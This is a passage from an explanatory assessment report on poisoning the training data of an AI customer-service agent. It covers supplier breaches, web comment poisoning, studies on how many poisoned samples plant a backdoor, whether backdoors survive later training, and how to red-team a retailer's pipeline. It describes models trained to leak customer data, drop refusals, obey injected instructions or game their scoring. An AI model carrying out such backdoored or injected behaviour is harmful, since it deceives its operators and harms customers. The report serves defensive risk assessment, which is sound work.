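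Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, traced a security incident to an access key that it had issued to Fireworks (*An update on our recent security incident*). According to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026), the key gave access to old recordings of Cursor's coding agent at work, most of them from 2025. The key was read-only, so the attackers couldn't use it to change the recordings. But some recordings still contained passwords and keys, which the attackers used to enter more of Cursor's systems.

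On October 29, attackers replaced an add-on in Cursor's marketplace with a malicious copy. The copy was available for about 11 hours and tried to give the attackers remote access to each developer's computer. Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that up to 5,000 developers were exposed.

In this case, the attackers went from access to tampering in a little over three weeks. They tampered with software, and none of the notices reports altered training data. Data suppliers should still worry about this path, because some of them sell recorded agent sessions. If supplier A says that outsiders could only have read its files, the assessor should ask what those files contained.

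Fireworks seems to have worried about how customers' datasets reach it. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the November notice, reports that the company temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading training datasets themselves.

Uber also lost data through Fireworks, in its case records of drivers' licences. The attacker used credentials that Uber had authorised Fireworks to hold, and Uber's alarms never went off. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses.

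### Two million traceable secrets

Incident notices are limited as evidence because they cover only the breaches that somebody noticed. The industrial security company Dragos looked for leaks directly. From July to November 2026, a team led by its chief research officer, HD Moore, sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained bait, such as a working key to an empty cloud account or a unique web address. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, explains that the team used each secret in only one prompt, sent to one provider. If anyone tried the key, Dragos knew which provider had leaked it.

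*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports break-ins at three providers. The earliest dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew about its breach until Dragos told it, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). In the largest breach, attackers copied every request that Dragos sent during several short periods in late October and tried some of the stolen keys within hours.

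Some secrets leaked without a break-in. Resellers and a Chinese AI lab also used the bait, often when Dragos had chosen a setting meant to stop providers from keeping prompts. In response, OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests on to many providers, dropped three providers. It also withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 connections, some only as a precaution. Data suppliers make similar promises about who sees a client's instructions and how long they keep them, so an assessor should want better evidence than the promise.

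It is striking that the providers missed all three breaches, but three is a small sample. If providers normally noticed half of such breaches, they would still miss three in a row one time in eight. The accounts also don't include the number of providers that were not breached, so the study can't be used to estimate a rate of break-ins.

Companies that run models for others aren't data suppliers either, so the study applies to supplier A mainly by analogy. It applies directly if supplier A's conversations are recordings of an AI agent that an outside provider runs, because every conversation then passes through the provider's computers. An intruder there who could change the agent's answers could change the training data without access to the supplier's systems. Dragos measured only whether people read and used its prompts. Bait of this kind can't reveal an intruder who edits a record and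 never tries the key, although traceable markers may still help a client detect theft.

### Whether text planted on the web reaches a training set

Some of a model's training data comes from people who have never signed a contract with anyone. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that outsiders could alter well-known sources by editing Wikipedia or buying domains on a dataset publisher's list. It did not establish how much of the altered material would get past the cleaning that developers do before training.

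*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* took up that question in 2026, with comment sections as the way in. The researchers had online propaganda campaigns in mind, in which one operator controls a large number of automated accounts. Here the intended readers are crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training sets. For a planted comment to end up in a training set, three things have to happen:

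*P*(included) = *P*(page accepts comments) × *P*(comment survives extraction) × *P*(page survives filtering)

For the first factor, the researchers examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced real comments in stored copies of those pages with planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. The software that reduces a web page to plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

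The third factor is where most of the loss occurs. The researchers used the filters from Dolma 3, an openly published training set. Simple rules about such things as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, the language filters passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of what was left. Multiplied together, that is about 5.5%. The whole estimate is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the measured factors support the lower figure.)

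A chance of 0.13% matters because the web is very big. Wikipedia, for comparison, makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents. To get that many into the final set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages at 0.13%, or 170,000 at 0.15%, so the discrepancy makes little difference. The attack is probably easier than these figures suggest, because they include pages with no comment section, which an attacker would skip. On pages that do have one, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%.

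Other features of the study could make its estimate too high. The researchers posted nothing on real websites because doing so could have harmed people, so the estimate does not account for sites that block automated posting. It also rests on one set of filters, and a commercial developer may well use stricter ones. The estimate is best treated as rough. For an attack to work, the planted text must also affect the trained model's behavior, and in the study's own models later instruction tuning weakened the planted preferences.

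The filters removed most pages whether or not they contained planted text. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% survived, compared with 5.5% of those with planted comments, a difference the researchers don't consider significant. A client shouldn't count an ordinary quality filter as a defence against poisoning merely because it removes a lot of text. Having a model rewrite web text before training, as some developers also do, was more selective. It removed the signal from cruder kinds of poison, such as text meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims kept their meaning.

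The study also tested online adverts, which let anyone pay to put words on thousands of pages, but the adverts didn't get into the crawled text. A web page normally contains only an empty slot for an advert, which the reader's browser fills later by running a small program. Common Crawl saves the page before any such program runs. The researchers also tried a crawler that does run the programs, and concluded that the advert's main content still doesn't end up in the extracted text. Without these measurements, someone drawing up a supply map would probably have marked comments and adverts as equally open to outsiders.

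None of these percentages applies to supplier A, because an administrator there doesn't need to find a page that accepts comments, and the retailer doesn't run the conversations it buys through a web filter. The method still applies, because it splits a vague worry into steps that someone can measure one at a time.

### Two readings of a thin record

None of the incidents above is a confirmed case of a supplier delivering poisoned data that went into a model in public use. Either such attacks are rare or they go undetected.

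Suppose there are 500 data suppliers, attackers poison the deliveries of 2% of them in a year, and each case has a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that the public hears of none of the ten cases is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If nobody poisons anything, that chance is 100%. The absence of reports is therefore less than twice as likely when no suppliers are poisoned as when ten are, which makes it very weak evidence of safety. If each case had an 80% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing of none of the ten would be about one in ten million, and the absence of reports would be strong evidence of safety. These numbers are invented, but the strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on how often poisoning would become public.

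This probably wouldn't happen often. The three providers in the Dragos study missed thefts even though the thieves went on to use the stolen keys, and a poisoned sample leaves its victim much less to notice. Even a developer that found 200 doctored training examples might have no duty to tell anyone. Uber filed notices with state attorneys general over its stolen records, but laws of that kind mostly cover personal information.

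Data poisoning may be rare because most criminals have little financial reason to attempt it. The attackers in these incidents wanted things they could sell or use at once, such as keys, access to models, or files to hold for ransom. Someone who poisons data has to wait months for a client to train on it, may never learn whether the samples made it into the training set, and still needs a way to profit from the finished model. Poisoning may suit a government or a saboteur, who can wait and may not want money.

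For ordinary criminals, rarity seems the better explanation. The record is nearly useless for assessing patient attackers, since they would take the most care to stay out of it.

### Putting a likelihood on supplier A

An assessor can analyze supplier A much as the comment study analyzed the web, by estimating each step separately and recording where each estimate came from. The retailer and the ranges below are invented.

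| Step | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider gets into supplier A within a year | Breaches at Mercor, at Fireworks and at three providers in the Dragos study, with no count of similar firms that escaped | 5% to 20% |
| The outsider can edit finished conversations | Supplier A's own permissions and logs, which the assessor can ask to see | 30% to 80% |
| The outsider uses that ability to plant a backdoor | No confirmed case above; attackers mostly wanted quick money | 0.1% to 10% |

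Multiplying the low ends gives about 0.0015% a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.6%. These differ by a factor of roughly a thousand, so a single number in the final report would be false precision. The exercise is still worth doing because it shows that most of the uncertainty comes from the third range, which spans a factor of a hundred, while the first two each span a factor of four or less.

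Thinking about the retailer might narrow the third range, though more reading about breaches won't help much. The retailer's agent pays out money, so an ordinary criminal could profit directly from a backdoor in it, which isn't true of a model that summarises documents. That is a reason to favour the upper part of the range. The second range is the easiest to narrow, since supplier A can show who can change a conversation after review.

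The break-ins in the table were all by outsiders, so the assessor needs a separate estimate of how often employees turn hostile. The table also treats supplier A's risk as independent of other suppliers' risk. But when attackers corrupt a library that thousands of companies use, many suppliers can be compromised on the same day, so a client that splits its purchases between two of them gets less protection than it might expect.

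The estimate should change as new facts emerge. If supplier A tells the retailer that it installed one of the malicious LiteLLM versions on March 24 and that outsiders then used its stolen passwords, the first step no longer needs estimating, and the range for the other two is 0.03% to 8%. The next job would be to compare every conversation delivered since that date with a copy from before it, if supplier A has one.

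## Controlled experiments on how much poisoned data is needed and whether its effect lasts

The retailer's testers may alter up to 200 of the 40,000 conversations. Whether that is enough to change the agent depends on how models learn, and we can't determine that from breaches at data suppliers. Researchers study it by deliberately poisoning their own models, so they know exactly which samples are bad and can train a clean model for comparison. None of the experiments below used refund conversations, so an assessor has to judge which results are similar enough to rely on.

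### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack mainly as the percentage of training data poisoned, which makes large models look safe. An attacker who needs to poison 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens would have to supply 260 million tokens, roughly 2,000 novels.

Souly and colleagues tested whether the percentage of poisoned data is what matters. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions. The researchers ran each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds,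 for 72 models in all.

The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured it with perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict a text and high when the text looks random. They counted the attack as successful if adding the trigger raised the output's perplexity by more than 50, at which point the gibberish was noticeable.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data (420,000 of 260 billion tokens). For the smallest model on its standard training set, they made up 0.0035%, more than twenty times the share, but the effect was about the same.

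This is strong evidence for one crude behaviour. The true threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 250 documents, and the largest training set was nearly forty times smaller than the one Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 5. Souly and colleagues also say they did not demonstrate an attack that persists through realistic post-training, the fine-tuning and preference training that turn a raw model into a product. A behaviour planted with 250 documents may therefore not reach users.

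The team then tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German, on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its pretraining from a saved halfway point with 0.1% to 5% of the samples poisoned. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on, regardless of their share of the data. However, the model needed more poisoned samples in total when there were many in each batch, the small group of examples used for one update to the weights. The researchers suspect that the number of updates matters, but they didn't establish this.

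Their fine-tuning runs are closer to the retailer's case. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attack success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples.

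### Why the count mattered more than the percentage

The percentage of training data that is poisoned matters little because clean samples do little to undo the poison. The trigger hardly ever occurs in them, so they provide almost no evidence about what should follow it. Similarly, someone who meets a rare word fifty times will learn it however much else they read. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset some of the dilution when a developer scales up the model and its training data together.

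Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to the Llama runs, where *n* is the total number of samples and *β* the number of poisoned ones:

attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

The small exponent, 0.86^*β*, shrinks quickly as *β* grows, so the size of the dataset soon stops mattering. Solving for *β* gives

*β* = [ln ln *n* − ln ln(0.86 / attack success rate)] / 0.151

When the dataset grows from 1,000 samples to 100,000, ln ln *n* rises from 1.93 to 2.44, so the attacker needs only three or four more poisoned samples to reach the same success rate. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so this one is not a sound basis for predicting a result on a client's data.

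The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on training settings. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, raised the number needed to poison GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20 to 90. A client's ordinary training settings can therefore affect this number more than a hundredfold change in the amount of clean data.

If this explanation is right, the rule should fail when clean samples contain the same cue followed by normal behaviour. Such samples provide evidence against the poison, so the percentage of poisoned data should start to matter again.

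### A hostile provider of recorded agent sessions

Boisvert and colleagues ran the experiment that most resembles the retailer's worry. In it, a hostile data provider contributes recorded sessions of a customer-service agent. The agent works in τ-Bench, a simulated online shop, where it uses software tools to look up and change orders. The researchers had a strong model attempt 500 shop tasks ten times each and kept about 4,000 successful recordings. They then added poisoned recordings, in which the agent sends the customer's personal data to an outside server, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture.

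The attack success rate was 0% with 40 poisoned samples, about 1% with 80, and about 97% with 100. The poisoned agents completed about as many of the shop's tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a client that checked only task success would have found nothing wrong.

The jump between 80 and 100 samples is so abrupt that an assessor should be wary of the exact numbers. It still shows that testing only one dose can badly mislead. A red team that had stopped at 80 samples would have reported that the attack barely works, even though it is much more effective at 100.

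A second experiment used an agent that operates websites, with 45,000 recorded steps as clean data. The smallest number of poisoned samples with any effect was 225, and 454 gave 99% attack success. The attacker needed more samples than in the shop experiment but a smaller share of the data (1% instead of 2.5%), so neither a fixed count nor a fixed percentage carries over from one setting to the other. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, who changed the amount of clean data while holding the task fixed. Boisvert and colleagues changed the task, the type of sample and the amount of data together.

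Larger models were no more resistant to the attack. With 200 poisoned samples in the shop, the attack success rate was 47% for a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

The planted action made some difference. When the researchers taught the web agent to go to an attacker's website instead of leaking data, attack success was 69%, and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. An agent can leak data unnoticed in the middle of a task, but going to another website interrupts the task. An undeserved refund is probably more like a leak, because the agent can issue it and then answer the customer's question as usual.

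The same team tested the upstream route by placing hostile instructions in a tool or web page that the teacher agent used. This produced 200 poisoned recordings in the shop, 5% of the total. It also produced 1,242 out of 54,000 on the web, even though other models had labelled those recordings and discarded poor ones. Agents fine-tuned on these recordings obeyed the hostile instructions in 100% of shop tests and 92% of web tests.

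The researchers checked whether prompt injection alone could explain the result, since the test shows the finished agent the same hostile text. Before fine-tuning, the agent followed the text's instructions 17% of the time in the shop and 41% on the web, so training accounts for most of the effect in the shop and about half on the web.

### How far the threshold moves

Other teams have also looked for thresholds, mostly in small models. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) planted "Sure" as the reply to harmful requests and found a threshold near 50 poisoned samples, for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 samples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) needed even fewer. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones, called an adapter.

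*SilentCall* (2026) is important counterevidence because it also studied tool calls. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor reached 90% attack success with fewer than 750 poisoned samples, even when those samples made up almost half of the data.

| Experiment | Too few poisoned samples | Enough |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, pretraining | 100 | 250 |
| Souly and colleagues, switch to German, fine-tuning | not a single figure | 50 to 90 |
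| *The 'Sure' Trap* | 20 | about 50 |
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | 19 (about half of trials) | 23 at 1.5 billion parameters, 15 or fewer at 7 billion |
| Boisvert and colleagues, shop | 80 | 100 |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web | 225 (slight effect) | 454 |
| *SilentCall* | under 750 | about 1,000 |

The numbers in the last column range from 15 to about 1,000, partly because some teams required 90% success and others accepted 80%. But *SilentCall* and the shop experiment both taught small models to make a hostile tool call, and their thresholds still differ roughly tenfold. An assessor therefore can't assume that the client's threshold matches the one in the most similar row.

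*SilentCall* does support Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned samples matters and their share of the data doesn't. Near the threshold, however, whether a backdoor took hold depended on the random seed, and the training loss, the error measure engineers watch during a run, gave no warning. The abrupt jump that Boisvert and colleagues found could therefore occur at a somewhat different number in another run. Clean data still helped the attacker by making the backdoor less likely to activate without its trigger. When there were at least as many clean samples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models showed the behaviour in at most 2% of trials without the trigger.

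The results of *ToxScreen* (2026), which tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, are a reason not to rank models as safe or unsafe. A backdoor attack meant to make models misclassify text succeeded only 2% to 15% of the time on one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but close to 100% of the time on some smaller models. The same Llama model was the most susceptible of all to a backdoor that makes a model drop its refusals. A client that tests for one planted behaviour therefore learns little about how susceptible the model is to another.

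Ten poisoned samples can be enough even without a secret trigger. *PoisonForge* added 10 poisoned pairs to 1,000 clean ones so that a model would insert the attacker's content, such as a particular year or country, whenever it wrote a poem. Eleven of the 12 models inserted it in more than 70% of poems under the most effective version of the attack. The average over all versions was 38.8%, which is a better estimate for an attacker who can't experiment. Scores on three standard benchmarks moved by about one point on average, and the content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to other tasks.

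Two features of this design made the attack easier. None of the 1,000 clean samples belonged to the targeted task, so the model saw no normal poems in training. The retailer, by contrast, has 30,000 conversations of its own that show normal refund decisions. Each model also went through its training data six times, so ten poisoned pairs amounted to sixty exposures.

The training method seems to have mattered too. Attack success averaged 43.1% with LoRA but only 4.7% when the researchers trained all the weights. They think full training spreads the poison's signal over more weights. But their full training also used a learning rate one-tenth as high, and Souly and colleagues found that a lower learning rate raises the number of poisoned samples needed. Until someone separates the effect of the training method from that of the learning rate, a client doesn't have enough evidence to conclude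 that full fine-tuning is a defence.

Comparing a poisoned model with a cleanly trained one can show that the poison caused less of the failure than it first appears. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, used about 100 poisoned samples to make two small models dismiss every security alert from a user called Alice. Both poisoned models wrongly dismissed all of her malicious alerts, but one of them had already dismissed 71% after clean training. The poison can therefore account for at most 29 percentage points of that model's failure, against 80 for the other model. The retailer's scope statement requires a model trained without the altered conversations, and the testers should use it as the baseline for both the attack's success rate and the ordinary score.

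### Clean data that strengthens a poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data helps the attacker. If only the number of poisoned examples mattered, clean data should have no effect or help the defender a little.

In their main experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them, and it never answered Michael in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists, which the same model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never did so for anyone else. Training for as many steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so the longer training run doesn't explain the result.

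Their explanation is that the poisoned lists are ambiguous. Every one of them contains both the number task and the name Michael, so training can link German to either, and it mostly links it to the task. The clean lists contain the task without the name. They rule out the first link and leave the second. Clarke and colleagues express this in a small statistical model of how much of the behaviour appears when someone uses the trigger in ordinary conversation:

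*L* = 1 / [1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀)]

*n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean samples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's initial resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned samples alone give an *L* of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean samples raises it to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The formula is a hypothesis that fits the shape of the results but doesn't account for some of the team's other findings, such as a second model that learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned samples with no clean data.

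The effect also appeared with poison that people could see. In one dataset, a model gamed the scoring of its tasks under instructions that asked it to do so. A model trained only on these samples gave misaligned answers (broadly, harmful or hostile ones) to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same instructions, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate was 15.7% when the samples made up only 20% of the training set and the rest was normal answers to similar tasks. It fell to 6.0% when school maths problems replaced the normal answers.

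These experiments used two small language models and an image classifier, and nearly all of the language-model runs used LoRA. Extra clean data didn't always help the attacker. With 100,000 clean lists, the attack in the main experiment still needed about 500 poisoned ones. At very low poisoned shares, extra clean data began to weaken the effect once the average batch held fewer than one poisoned sample. If the retailer trains in batches of 32, its 200 altered conversations would average one for every six batches, so more clean data could well weaken this kind of poison.

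Either way, the test has to use the mixture that the retailer actually trains on. If the testers save money by fine-tuning on supplier A's 10,000 conversations alone, the agent may behave perfectly, yet adding the retailer's own 30,000 conversations could still produce a backdoor. Those conversations are clean data of the same kind that turned a harmless-looking dataset into a backdoor here.

### Whether the effect survives later training

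The debate over whether backdoors persist dates back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to contain them. Standard safety training failed to remove the backdoors, particularly in larger models. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues objected that Hubinger's team had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which an attacker might never get the chance to do.

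Zhang and colleagues therefore put the poison into pretraining, at 0.1% of the tokens, and trained models of up to 7 billion parameters. The poison was meant to teach four behaviours: producing gibberish, repeating a confidential prompt, complying with harmful requests, and favouring a particular product or false claim. They then applied clean fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The poison still had a measurable effect on every behaviour except compliance with harmful requests. Gibberish persisted even when the poison made up only 0.001% of the tokens.

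Results from more recent experiments conflict more sharply. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) planted an ordinary backdoor in coding agents and then fine-tuned them on 5,000 clean sessions. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) followed poisoned fine-tuning with clean DPO. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* covered the whole training sequence, from poisoned pretraining to clean reinforcement learning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimated how often planted comments reach a training set and also trained models to test whether such text would shift their preferences between rival companies.

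| Experiment | How the poison went in | Later clean training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, shop | Fine-tuning, 50% poisoned | Fine-tuning, up to 5,000 samples | Over 90% attack success |
| Boisvert and colleagues, shop | Fine-tuning, 5% poisoned | Reinforcement learning on 200 tasks | 99.6%, from 99.7% |
| *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* | Fine-tuning, 50% poisoned | Fine-tuning, 5,000 sessions | 40% at 7 billion parameters and 49% at 3 billion, from 100% |
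| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Fine-tuning, 2% poisoned | DPO | No visible effect, from over 90% |
| Souly and colleagues, switch to German | Pretraining | More pretraining | Slow decay from almost 100% |
| Souly and colleagues, harmful requests | Start of fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, up to 100,000 samples | Close to zero |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Pretraining, 0.1% poisoned | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | 20% attack success |
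| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | Pretraining, 0.1% poisoned | Fine-tuning | 4% and 14% of the preference shift in the two largest models |

Some of the disagreement is about what "persistent" means. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training. In the comment study, poison moved the largest model's preference by 19 points, and 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning. One team could report that as persistence and another as near-complete removal. The share of the effect that remained also depended on the dose. At the highest dose it was under 15% in the two largest models, but at the two lower doses it was about a fifth in the largest model.

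The training stage at which a backdoor was inserted can't be the main explanation for the rest, because the five backdoors inserted during fine-tuning ranged from fully retained to completely lost. Stage might still have some effect, since a behaviour learned late has less training ahead of it.

Dose alone doesn't seem to explain whether the effect lasts. Before Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned their models on clean data, they trained them on sets that were half poison in the shop and a quarter poison on the web, far more than a supplier could slip in unnoticed. The coding agents also started from a set that was half poison and had about the same amount of clean fine-tuning, but they lost more than half of their attack success. The reinforcement learning run started at only 5% poison and lost none.

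In pretraining, the amount of poisoned data clearly does matter. When *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reduced the poison from 0.1% to 0.01% or less, the backdoor appeared on at most 1.4% of prompts at the end. The 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues made up less than 0.01% of the training data, so their success is weak evidence that a more complicated behaviour would reach users.

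Whether the later training contradicts the planted behaviour seems to matter more. Souly and colleagues took a Pythia model with a planted habit of switching to German and trained it on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, and attack success fell almost to zero. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples brought it below 30%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the only behaviour that didn't persist was compliance with harmful requests, which is also the one that safety training directly opposes.

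The reinforcement learning result fits the same pattern. Boisvert and colleagues rewarded their agent only for completing tasks, and none of the tasks contained the trigger. Its task success rose from 35% to 45%, but it never lost reward for leaking data. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that harmless reinforcement learning can even strengthen a planted behaviour.

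This explanation has exceptions too. In the comment study, most of the preference shift vanished even though nobody had trained the models to be fair to the disfavoured companies. The Llama models that lost their backdoor after 100,000 clean samples hadn't been trained against the trigger either. The amount of later training probably matters as well, since those models had twenty times as many samples as the shop agents. Larger models held on to backdoors better in *Sleeper Agents* but held on to preferences less well in the comment study, so model size doesn't settle whether an effect lasts.

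Later training therefore may or may not remove a backdoor, and neither the client nor the red team can assume either outcome. Testing too early can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, attack success rose from 0.2% straight after pretraining to 22.5% after clean fine-tuning, presumably because the model couldn't work as an agent before fine-tuning.

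### What 100 altered conversations might do to the retailer's agent

A hundred altered conversations would be 1% of supplier A's delivery and 0.25% of the retailer's training set. In the simulated shop, 100 poisoned samples among about 4,000 gave 97% attack success. If success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data, 100 would also push the attack success rate on the retailer's agent far above the 10% threshold for concern. One freelancer who writes 300 conversations for supplier A could produce all 100.

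If the share matters instead, the attacker would need 1,000 poisoned conversations (2.5% of 40,000), a tenth of everything supplier A delivers. The freelancer couldn't manage that. The administrator could, but would leave much more for a reviewer to find.

The evidence favours the view that the number of poisoned samples matters, rather than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data a hundredfold, but tested only changes in what a model writes. *SilentCall* varied it for tool calls and found a much higher threshold, but never used more than 3,181 clean samples. Boisvert and colleagues didn't vary it in the shop. The retailer needs to know whether about 100 poisoned samples would still be enough for a customer-service agent when the clean conversations rise from 4,000 to nearly 40,000, and none of these experiments tested that.

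The web experiment is the closest in size, with 45,000 clean samples, and 225 poisoned ones had only a slight effect. Its samples were single steps on a website, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the retailer's limit of 200 may or may not be enough for the attack to work. A successful attack would show that 200 are enough, but a failed one would show only that 200 were too few in those runs. Because an administrator could alter 10,000, the parties would do well to agree on a second, larger dose before they start.

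Persistence matters less for supplier A's data than for the base model, because the retailer fine-tunes last and releases the result. It becomes important at the next update if the retailer saves time by continuing from the current agent. Any backdoor in that agent would then be present when the new version's training starts, and the experiments above give conflicting results on whether it would survive. Starting again from the original base model and leaving out a suspect delivery removes that delivery's effect.

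## Testing the client's own training pipeline

Published experiments don't show whether an attacker would need about 100 or about 1,000 altered conversations to plant a backdoor in the retailer's agent. The red team can test this directly by training the agent on altered conversations in a copy of the retailer's training pipeline that can't reach customers.

Testing the client's own pipeline is worth paying for, even though many laboratories have run similar tests, because results carry over poorly from one task to another, even within a single study. *PoisonForge* fitted a statistical model to 288 attacks on a poem-writing task, then used it to predict whether attack success would be below 20%, above 50% or in between. The predictions were right 71% of the time for language models left out of the fitting. On two story-writing tasks, they were right only 48% and 38% of the time, compared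 with 33% for blind guessing. Average attack success was 39% for the poems but 22% and 12% for the stories.

Accuracy on the story tasks rose to 75% and 83% after the researchers refitted the forecast on all the other tasks and added the length of each task's input. But they chose input length after seeing the first forecasts fail, and they had only three tasks to work with, so the result is weak evidence that the forecast would work on refund conversations.

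### Five levels of demonstration

"We backdoored the model" can mean anything from an effect seen only in the lab to a refund command that goes through. The red team should therefore state which of five levels it has reached.

| Level | What the evidence shows | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In the literature | Somebody planted a similar behaviour in some model | Whether the client's model, data and settings would give the same result |
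| 2. On the client's base model | That model learns the behaviour from the client's mix of data | Whether altered data would get as far as training |
| 3. Through the client's intake | Altered data passes the client's real checks | Whether enough of it passes, and whether the effect lasts |
| 4. In the release candidate | The behaviour is present in the version that the client would release | Whether the rest of the product would block it |
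| 5. In a copy of the product | The behaviour has the consequence that the client fears | How likely it is that a supplier is compromised |

The testers can combine the results from the different levels into one finding only if they use the same dose at each. Suppose the retailer's base model learns the behaviour from 200 altered conversations, but the retailer's intake process removes 120 of them. The model would then train on 80, and the result for 200 would no longer apply. The testers have to count how many altered conversations remain after each step, as *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* did for planted comments. Boisvert and colleagues made a similar calculation for their simulated shop. The strictest of the four screening models they tried would have left 158 of 200 poisoned recordings, and 100 had been enough for the attack to work in another of their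 experiments.

For Level 4, the testers examine the agent as customers would get it, after any later training and with the retailer's standing instructions in place. For Level 5, they connect it to a copy of the refund system with the real limits switched on. A cap on refunds or a fraud check might stop the command there. If only the cap stops it, the retailer should know that before anyone decides to raise the cap.

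Even a Level 5 result is no evidence that supplier A is compromised, because the testers altered the conversations themselves.

### Copying the pipeline

The copy has to include everything that happens to a delivery between upload and release: the intake filters, the mixing with help-desk conversations, and the training settings. Engineers who rebuild a pipeline for a test are often tempted to accept the training software's default settings, some of which matter a great deal. One setting determines whether the model is trained only on its replies or also on predicting the user's words. In *PoisonForge*, training on both cut average attack success from 38.6% to 17.7%. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned samples needed also depended on where in the training run they appeared, so the copy should shuffle the data exactly as the retailer does.

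Before altering anything, the testers should run the copied pipeline on a snapshot of the data used to train the current agent, then compare the resulting model with that agent on the retailer's usual test. The two won't be identical, but if their scores differ by more than scores vary between repeated runs of the copy, something in the copy is probably wrong.

The altered conversations should then go through the retailer's real intake. If a filter removes them, the testers record that and don't rewrite the conversations to get past it, because the result would then depend on the testers' ingenuity. They then run the training again with the altered conversations added after intake, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the agent stayed clean because the filter worked or because the model wouldn't have learned the behaviour anyway. The report must state that this second run bypassed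 intake. Testing whether the retailer's defenders can find altered conversations without a warning requires a separate blind test.

### A behaviour that is harmless and easy to see

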